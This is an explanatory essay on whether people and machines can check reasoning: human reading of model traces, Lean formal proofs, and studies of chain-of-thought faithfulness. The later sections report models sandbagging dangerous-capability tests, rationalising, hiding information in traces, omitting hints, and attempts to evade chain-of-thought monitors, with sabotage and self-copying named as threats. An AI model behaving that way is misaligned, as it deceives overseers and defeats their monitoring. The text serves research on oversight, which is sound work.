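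The nine readers also looked for errors in different places. One first checked whether the model's plan was reasonable, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third searched the repetitive passages. Reading a long trace selectively works only if the reader can tell which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much individual steps influenced the answer, then tried to identify the influential ones from the text alone. This worked reasonably well when the answer was wrong but hardly at all when it was right. So when a correct answer hides an error in the reasoning, the text gives readers little help in deciding what to skip.

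Self-correction can help a model reach the right answer, but it also leaves abandoned statements in the trace, so a reader has to keep track of which statements still stand. A model can also start treating a doubtful statement as fact. In one trace that Chen and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1 recalled some baseball statistics from 1977 and added that it wasn't sure of them. Later it treated them as established facts, although it had found no new evidence. Someone who started reading at the later passage would have no reason to doubt the statistics.

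Chen and colleagues built a program that marks suspicious sentences and draws the links between steps. They tested it on 13 traces averaging 156 sentences each. It flagged 80% of the false sentences, but about 70% of its flags were false alarms. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors and raised fewer false alarms, but more than half of its flags were still wrong. Sixteen people who tried the program rated its help in locating faulty steps at 6.25 out of 7 on average. Their ratings suggest that a better layout can make a long trace easier to handle, but they reflect people's opinions of the program rather than how many errors they found.

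### Drift from ordinary English

Training that rewards only the answer does nothing to keep a model's reasoning trace readable. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that traces might eventually drift away from natural language, and newer models show some signs of this. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the reasoning text of its Mythos 5 model was "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models and contained more jargon.

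*The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, collects evidence about OpenAI's models. Published extracts from the reasoning of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain words such as "marinade" and "illusions" in places where they make no obvious sense. The discussion also cites Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety. Apollo found that non-Latin script made up 0.55% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning, a small share but about 34 times GPT-5's 0.016%.

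Readers can see that a word is in a foreign script and look it up. An English word that the model uses with an unusual meaning could do more harm, because a reader might not notice. Researchers disagree about whether the odd words have a function or are accidental by-products of training. If they have no function, a reader can safely ignore them.

The evidence is patchy because companies publish few reasoning traces from their strongest models. Emmons and colleagues scored five models, all from 2025, to provide a baseline for detecting later changes. A company with access to the full traces of a newer model could repeat the test and publish the result.

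In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared the reasoning that helps a model with the reasoning that people find readable. They trained four small models on questions about events that overlap in time, pairing correct answers with different kinds of reasoning. These were DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries or later explanations of those traces, and short, correct traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on DeepSeek-R1's own traces. The program's traces were among the least useful.

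Readers found the program's traces easier to follow than DeepSeek-R1's. Twenty-five people rated each kind on a five-point scale for whether they could follow each step without confusion, and the program's traces scored 4.84 to DeepSeek-R1's 3.46. Readers also found DeepSeek-R1's traces far more mentally demanding. Emmons and colleagues' AI rater gave traces from the same model 99.2% for legibility. The two results don't contradict each other, because the questions were different, but they are a reason to check an AI rater's scores against those of human readers.

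Bhambri and colleagues tested which traces other models learn from best, not whether a model reasons worse when it has to write readably. The legibility tax is more direct evidence on that. Summaries were a compromise in the Bhambri study. People found them almost as easy to follow as the program's traces (4.54 out of 5), and they were more useful for training, but a summary may leave out the step with the mistake.

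### Legible to whom?

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model also helped people, and there is reason to doubt that what helps a small model always helps people. Roytburg and colleagues measured how useful the traces of 12 openly available reasoning models were to much weaker models. They gave a weak model the beginning of a trace that had led to a correct answer, had it finish the problem, and repeated this with longer and longer parts of the trace. A trace scored well if the weak model was often right across these lengths.

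GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its traces ranked eleventh in usefulness to the weak models. Emmons and colleagues' AI rater had given its traces 99.7% for legibility, so that rating and usefulness to weak models measure different things. More accurate models tended to have less useful traces, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness.

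Longer traces tended to be more useful to the weak models, and Kimi-K2-Thinking's were among the longest and most repetitive. Chen and colleagues' readers complained about both length and repetition. Repeating every small step several times may help a weak model but make the reasoning harder for a person to follow. Roytburg and colleagues did not test their traces on people, so this conflict is only a possibility.

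The researchers did test whether the weak models could judge if a solution was correct. In mathematics, the weak models judged solutions more accurately when they came from reasoning models whose traces had scored well for usefulness. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for trace length. They suggest that a checker can redo a line of algebra from what is on the page, but can't check a scientific claim without facts that the trace may not supply.

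The same applies to people. Suppose a trace about pain relief contains the claim that an adult can safely take 8 grams of paracetamol a day, followed by a calculation that this allows eight doses of 1 gram. A pharmacist would spot the error in the first claim, because the usual limit is 4 grams a day. A patient could understand every word, confirm that the doses add up to 8 grams, and still miss the error.

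## Mathematical proof: checking by people and checking by machines

Mathematicians expect an author to show more of the reasoning than readers in any other field do. A proof is supposed to contain or cite everything its conclusion depends on, so a trained reader shouldn't need outside facts like those the paracetamol patient lacked. If people can ever follow reasoning well enough to catch its errors, they should be able to do so in a proof.

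### How well mathematicians check proofs

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave eight research mathematicians four short arguments for the claim that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. One was a valid proof, and the other three contained serious logical errors. In an earlier study, undergraduates working without help had done no better than chance on the same four arguments. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) point out that even Weber's mathematicians agreed unanimously on only two of them. One mathematician dissented on another argument, and two dissented on the last.

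Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) found more disagreement in a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*. They asked 109 research mathematicians whether one argument from undergraduate calculus was valid, and their answers differed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and participants who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

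Two readers of a proof may notice the same gap and disagree about whether the author was entitled to leave it, so disagreement doesn't prove that anyone overlooked a mistake. For *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. They found strong consensus on the typical proofs, but disagreement over one argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer.

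Gaps do make errors harder to catch, though. Inglis and Alcock recorded eye movements and found that mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more than students did, which suggests that they were working out the unstated reason for each step. Students spent proportionately more time on surface features such as formulas. To check a step with an unstated reason, a reader has to notice that it needs one, work out what the author had in mind and judge whether that is correct. The mathematicians in Weber's study sometimes tried a few examples instead, or supplied their own reason. A reader who does this may correctly conclude that the step holds but miss that the author's reason for it was wrong.

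Human checking has caught important errors in longer proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Nobody could have found the gap by testing the theorem on particular numbers, because the theorem is true and has no counterexamples. Wiles needed a year to repair the proof, with help from a former student, Richard Taylor.

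Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture combined about 300 pages of argument with a very large computer calculation. The conjecture is that the way supermarkets stack oranges has the highest possible average density (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*). After several years' work, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the calculations. They had the reasoning and the expertise to read it, but there was too much to check. Hales then led a team that rewrote the whole proof for a computer to check, which they finished in 2014.

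### A small program that checks every step

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, the proof assistant used in the recent AI work, a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. Given "if n is even, then n² is even" and "6 is even", the kernel accepts "6² is even". If the author leaves out "6 is even", the kernel rejects the step, however obvious the missing fact is to a person.

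Nobody writes every step by hand. Short commands start searches that fill in the routine parts, and a language model can write the rest. Users don't have to trust any of these tools, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. A search that goes wrong normally leads to a rejected proof and wasted time.

Users do have to trust the kernel. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who writes the blog Xena, mentions in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could make it accept a false statement. One safeguard is to check the proof with a second kernel that other people wrote, so that a false proof would pass only if both kernels accepted it. Lean's comparator tool can do this, and it also checks that the proof establishes the required statement and uses only permitted axioms.

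The people checking a proof don't need to understand all of it. Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. According to a presentation from the makers of Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, and simplified it, without fully understanding it. The team presumably had to understand each piece well enough to write it in Lean, but the software checked whether the pieces fitted together.

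### Two very long proofs

In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into indivisible parts called simple groups, and one theorem classifies all of these parts. Scientific American (2015) put its proof at between 10,000 and 15,000 pages, scattered across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Few if any people could check all of it, and Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, count trust and consensus among the themes of the proof's history. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2024), a forum for Lean users, one participant thought the proof's length would make it hopeless to get people to formalise it.

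Two years later, AI agents did it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Along the way they found many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy.

The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that the classification depends on. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. So for 40 years the published proof of a true theorem rested on a false claim, much as the pupil's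 correct answer of 1/4 rested on a false rule.

People's record of checking proofs is better than that example suggests. Thirty-four problems in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages, and none of them overturned the classification. It is also unclear how many people had checked the faulty passage, so the case is stronger evidence that important arguments can go unchecked than that experts read them badly.

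Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem revealed no comparable error. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents usually checked that an intermediate statement was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones early. The finished proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and passed two external checkers.

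In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard says mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about Fermat's Last Theorem from the result, since he was already 99.9% sure the existing proof was sound. The result interests him because it shows that machines can now check thousands of pages of difficult literature in days.

Almost no one could follow the Fermat proof by reading it. At one line a second for eight hours a day, reading it would take about 15 months, and the reader would probably understand little. A machine can check it, but this takes unusual equipment. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

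### What people still have to check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person has to check that the statement matches what the mathematician meant.

Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and the statement doesn't exclude it, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but a sound kernel would reject any proof of it, so somebody who tried to prove it would discover the mistake.

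A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* uses the example that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Suppose the Lean version says instead that every prime number equal to 4 is odd. No prime number equals 4, so the statement has no counterexamples and counts as true, and the kernel accepts a useless proof.

The amount people must read to rule this out varies greatly. Fermat's Last Theorem takes a few lines to state, and comparator confirmed that Anthropic's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 simple groups that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

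Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably leave out a real one, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a successful proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple" that fits too few groups.

Of 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 in which the code formalizes a different result and doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who learns only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

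Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the readable argument beside it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean's kernel had no access to the original argument, so it couldn't detect the error.

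Weber's mathematicians made the same kind of repair when they supplied their own reason for a step. Like Kim and Lee's translations, this kind of repair can hide the original mistake. Axiom's project exposed the 1986 error because the company compared the formal proof with the literature and reported the differences.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. For example, one estimate in the written paper is stronger than the closest Lean version, which needs an extra derivative. They claim only that the Lean proof doesn't verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, likewise found that intermediate results in Anthropic's proof don't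 always match the papers they came from, though none of the differences Asher investigated established an error in either the proof or the papers.

### Does a person have to be able to survey a proof?

Philosophers argued about this long before AI could write proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match, using a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this was not a proof in the traditional sense. As Weber summarises the view, a proof must convince mathematicians, be possible to write out formally, and be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can understand it.

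No mathematician had read through and checked the computer's part of the four-colour proof. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on evidence that the machine worked, as a physicist relies on an instrument. He compared this to a community that comes to accept results because a brilliant mathematician named Simon says so. He argued that accepting the theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof, though he didn't want them to reject it.

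Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this doesn't make surveyability part of what a proof is. On that view, surveying a proof matters less once there is another good way to check it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that traditional proofs also rest on empirical trust, because anyone who accepts a long hand calculation trusts that the person doing it made no mistakes. The Kepler case supports their argument, since the expert referees who read that proof were only 99% certain of it.

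Proof assistants weaken the comparison with Simon too. Simon offers no steps, whereas a Lean proof contains all of them, and a sceptic can check it with a different kernel. Appel and Haken's original program offered much less protection against error, because nobody had formally verified it. People still need to understand the statement, the definitions and the kernel, so Tymoczko's requirement still applies to those.

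People want proofs for reasons besides catching errors. Buzzard still plans to write a guide that lets readers explore a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic agrees that formal proofs shouldn't replace explanations that people can understand. But to find out whether a proof contains a false step, every step must be explicit and a sound checker must test them all, whether or not anyone understands them.

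### Fields without such a checker

Some engineers also check software this way. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that people have used proof assistants to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. The engineers still have to check that the formal specification describes what they want the software to do, just as mathematicians have to check the statement of a theorem.

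Medicine, law, history and hiring have no comparable checker for whole arguments, because the important steps depend on facts about the world or on judgement. A kernel can't establish that a witness is honest or that a delay was reasonable. In physics, a proof assistant can check the algebra but not whether the equations describe the violin.

Somebody could write the paracetamol argument in Lean, with "an adult can safely take 8 grams a day" as an assumption, and prove that eight doses of 1 gram are safe. Lean's kernel would accept the proof, because the conclusion follows from the assumption. A pharmacist would still have to read the assumption to see that it is false.

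## Faithfulness in models: whether the shown reasoning produced the answer

The third premise is that the reasoning shown is connected to what produced the answer. A reader who only wants to check the argument doesn't need this to be true. If a language model writes that 91 isn't prime because 7 times 13 is 91, the reader can do the multiplication.

A reader who wants to predict what the model will do next needs to know whether the shown reasoning produced the answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. The principle is reasonable, but a reader who assumed it had produced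 the first choice would have wrongly predicted the second.

Readers of a reasoning trace may also want to know the model's motive. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. The wrong answers are harmless in themselves, but the reason for them is dangerous, because a developer who attributed them to ignorance might release the model without safeguards. A trace containing an ordinary-looking chemistry mistake would encourage the developer to blame ignorance.

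### Three kinds of unfaithful trace

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways a trace can fail to match the computation behind an answer. One is rationalisation, where the question and prompt have already determined the answer and the trace only supplies reasons for it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a note stating that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation of several steps and made up some of the arithmetic to reach 4.

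In another kind, the model needs to write something before it answers, but the text doesn't describe what the network is computing. Every extra token gives the network another round of calculation, whatever the token is. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models solved problems they had previously failed when they were allowed to produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering.

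The remaining kind is hidden encoding, or steganography, in which the trace reads normally but its word choice or word order carries information that a reader can't see. For example, a model might write "therefore" whenever a running total is odd and "so" whenever it is even.

Researchers plant hints to look for rationalisation, cut or alter reasoning traces to look for text that doesn't describe the computation, and reword traces to look for hidden encoding. None of these tests can detect all three problems.

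### Planting a hint

In a hint test, a model answers the same question twice, once without a hint and once with one that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of faithfulness in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Barez and colleagues describe it, the prompt contained multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The reasoning traces never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, points out that this result rules out the simplest picture, in which the question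 affects the answer only through the trace.

Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt told them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard exams. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed trace was not evidence of faithfulness.

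Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six types of hint on 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. It did in 69.7% of cases overall, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The type of hint made a large difference:

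| What the hint contained | Share of traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| A claim that the model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| The opinion of a Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| A tag that seemed to hold the answer key | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automatic grader would accept | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

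These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Yanda Chen and colleagues reported for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judge may have been more lenient. Young also tried a second scoring method, which first searched each trace for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as acknowledging the hint. This raised DeepSeek-R1's figure to 94.8% and moved the professor hint from second-lowest to highest, at 97.3%, presumably because a trace can mention a professor without acknowledging that the answer depends on what the professor thinks.

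A user who sees only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces in Young's study referred to the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information in their answers, though an answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include it.

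### What a missing hint proves

A model may switch to the hinted answer by chance. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports a test in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 198 science questions twice without hints. It got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If hints had pointed to the correct answers, a researcher might have attributed all 16 changes to the hints and called the traces unfaithful for not mentioning them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which makes such coincidences less likely but doesn't exclude them.

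A trace can also leave out one influence without inventing the rest. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The study replaced traces that had failed a hint test with three dots. Where the answer then changed, the trace had contributed to it, even though it was incomplete. This is a fair defence of the trace as a partial record, but it would be little help to someone who needed to know about the hint.

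A trace can also omit a misleading hint that had no effect on the answer. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their original answers in 67–76% of cases, and many of those traces didn't mention the hint. Earlier studies had counted all of these traces as faithful. Whether a trace should mention a hint the model saw and ignored depends on what the reader wants from the trace.

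Hint tests also work less well on newer models, whose answers are harder to change with a hint. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

### Cutting and altering the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed a model's reasoning trace but not the question. In one example, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the trace to 20% and let the model continue, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%. The model was evidently using the figures in the trace, since the figure in the question was still 24%.

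The model's written reasoning didn't always affect its answer. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without written reasoning, so it probably didn't rely on that reasoning for most of them. Reasoning can also change answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, it often changed the answer, but accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%.

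Lanham and colleagues also replaced traces with dots to test whether the extra computation alone would help, but accuracy did not improve. They then had another model reword the traces without seeing the question, which should remove any information hidden in the exact wording, and accuracy stayed about the same. These results are reasonable evidence that the model wasn't relying on filler or hidden codes, but they cover only one model from 2023. The later filler experiment that Barez and colleagues cite shows that models can be trained to benefit from meaningless text.

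An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. Suppose a model is finding the square root of 144 and someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its trace. According to Barez and colleagues, the model may still answer 12, because networks often have several routes to the same result and can use one when another is blocked. They take this as a sign that the model wasn't relying on the step, but it could also mean that the model relied on the step the first time and used a different route once it was gone.

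### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Mayne and colleagues tested faithfulness without hints or altered traces. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict how the model will answer a similar question. They asked 18 models from 5 families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to answer questions such as whether a patient described in a few lines has heart disease, and to explain each answer. Five other models then predicted how each model would answer a second question that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it.

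The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The conclusions were the same when the researchers used reasoning traces instead of the explanations.

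Part of this gain has nothing to do with faithfulness, because any sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease could help a predictor, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues checked this by substituting an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This is good evidence that models' explanations contain some information about their own workings, but the substitutes gave about nine-tenths of the benefit.

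Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like the one about the car, where the average score was 6%, and most on diabetes, where it was 43%. The models had no obvious incentive to misrepresent their reasoning, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how the results would apply to a model that did.

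Outsiders depend mostly on what developers choose to publish about the faithfulness of their newest models. Davies and Bearman reviewed these disclosures up to October 2026. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggested that the model's traces were less faithful in some scenarios than those of a previous-generation model. Anthropic's internal audits still found unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind doesn't regularly report on faithfulness, and none of the three companies publishes tests for all three kinds of unfaithfulness.

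### The sceptics' case

Barez and colleagues think these failures occur because a language model does many things in parallel, whereas a trace is a single sequence of text. To divide 24 by 3, the model may recall the fact, recognise a multiple of 8 and calculate the result all at once. The trace can describe only one of these at a time, and usually leaves out the others.

In a few simple cases, researchers have directly compared a model's explanation of its answer with the computation that produced it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while other parts did more ordinary addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

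Traces can also contain mistakes that the model corrects without saying so. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a trace gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, to work out the perimeter. The 13 can't have come from the written steps. Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace isn't enough to explain a model's decision without further checks, and they complain that many researchers treat it as if it were. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought presented it as a way to make models interpretable.

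Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and object even to calling the text a reasoning trace. They accept that writing it improves a model's answers. But since training typically rewards only the answer, the text may help the model without meaning what it appears to mean. DeepSeek, for example, highlighted an "aha moment" in which its model seemed to have a sudden insight. When a person says "aha", something has usually just changed in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the model has no comparable internal state, and that "aha" affects its next step only by adding a word to the text it is working from.

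Barez and colleagues support this view with the finding that models trained on random or corrupted traces performed about as well as models trained on correct ones. This suggests that valid steps aren't what makes a trace useful for training. It is weaker evidence about whether a particular trace influenced a particular answer, and in the television example the trace's content plainly did influence the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found the same in newer models. Inserting new reasoning into a trace reliably changed the answer, but the models rarely mentioned the inserted reasoning when explaining those answers.

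### The reply from necessity

Korbak and colleagues agree that traces are incomplete, but argue that on a hard enough task, the model has to write some of its reasoning in the trace. Suppose a model has to follow 500 instructions, each of which uses the result of the one before. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A result from a late layer can't go back to an early layer for further processing unless the model writes it down and reads it again. If 500 steps are too many for one pass through the layers, the model has to write some intermediate results in the text.

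Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally read those results, because models learn to use words from human writing. They expect many of the most serious kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage or a model copying itself to another computer undetected, to need long planning. Models also often write down plans when they may not need to, and traces have included phrases such as "Let's sabotage". Korbak and colleagues regard this as a useful habit that future models could lose, whereas a model that needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task would have to keep doing so.

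Emmons and colleagues argued in another 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, that the hint experiments tested the wrong thing, because a model can take in "the professor thinks it's A" in a single pass and has no need to write about it. According to Bürger and colleagues, Emmons's team found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability in experiments on tasks that did need a reasoning trace.

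METR tested the idea by making the hints harder. It used mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. Some of the 131 hints gave the answer outright, and others took work to decipher. In one hint, two colleagues discuss a riddle by email and mention that adding 4 to its solution gives the target answer. METR counted a hint as needing a reasoning trace if the model almost never deciphered it when it had to answer immediately.

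METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness. Suppose the hint is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model falsely writes in its trace that a dream suggested multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. METR counted such a trace as faithful because it contains every step from the hint to the answer. In 21,272 runs where the model needed a trace to use the hint, METR found only three in which the trace may have left out both the steps and any mention of the hint.

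Even incomplete traces were enough to detect the use of hints. Another model, OpenAI's o3, was given the problem, the trace and the answer, but not whether there had been a hint. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used one and correctly left 96.2% of the others unflagged. It did almost as well on hints that were easy enough to use without writing anything. Specialists spent 119 hours trying to get the models to use hints without detection, but couldn't overturn the result for the hard hints.

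The test was easier than real monitoring in some ways. METR's prompts told the models to use the hints, which produced odd-looking traces. The runs without hints used different problems, which the models could sometimes solve, whereas a monitor watching for sabotage would have to distinguish good from bad behaviour on the same kind of task. METR also expects traces to be much less informative about simple behaviour, such as letting an applicant's race affect a CV assessment.

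### Does the misbehaviour need the writing?

The reply depends on the claim that hard tasks need written reasoning. If a model can do the task without writing, the trace may be only a plausible story. Lanham and colleagues found an early sign of this in 2023. On seven of eight tasks, a trace changed the answers of a medium-sized model more often than those of a much larger one. Newer models can do considerably more without writing, as OpenAI acknowledged for GPT-6 Astra. A different design could also remove the bottleneck by sending results from late layers directly back to early ones. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that GPT-6 Astra works partly this way, which OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed.

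Even when a model needs a written trace to complete a task, it may not need to write out the part of the reasoning that a reader cares about. Bürger and colleagues imagine a model that diagnoses a patient from laboratory results. It may have to convert the results into familiar units in writing, but it can take the patient's age into account in a single pass. The trace would then be necessary for the diagnosis but still omit the effect of age.

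They tested this on thyroid cases too hard for the models to diagnose without writing out a reasoning trace. For each case, they compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with and without a particular detail, such as the patient's sex. Suppose the model is right in 50 runs out of 100 when the prompt includes the patient's sex, and in 40 out of 100 when it doesn't. At least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20%, must have depended on that detail. A trace needn't list every small influence, but if only 1 in 50 mentions the patient's sex, most of the relevant traces have left out something important.

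In the experiment, some correct answers needed a reasoning trace, meaning the models had less than a 1% chance of giving them without one. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these answers, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either. Rationalisation can't explain this, because the models were so unlikely to have reached these answers before writing the trace. However, the method can't identify which individual answers were affected, and the strongest models might behave differently from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models tested.

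Bürger and colleagues therefore replace the single question of whether a trace is necessary with four levels:

- **Level 0:** the model may not need the trace at all.
- **Level 1:** it needs the trace to reach the answer.
- **Level 2:** it can't process the thing being monitored, such as the effect of age, separately from the trace.
- **Level 3:** it has to devote a long unbroken stretch of computation mainly to that thing.

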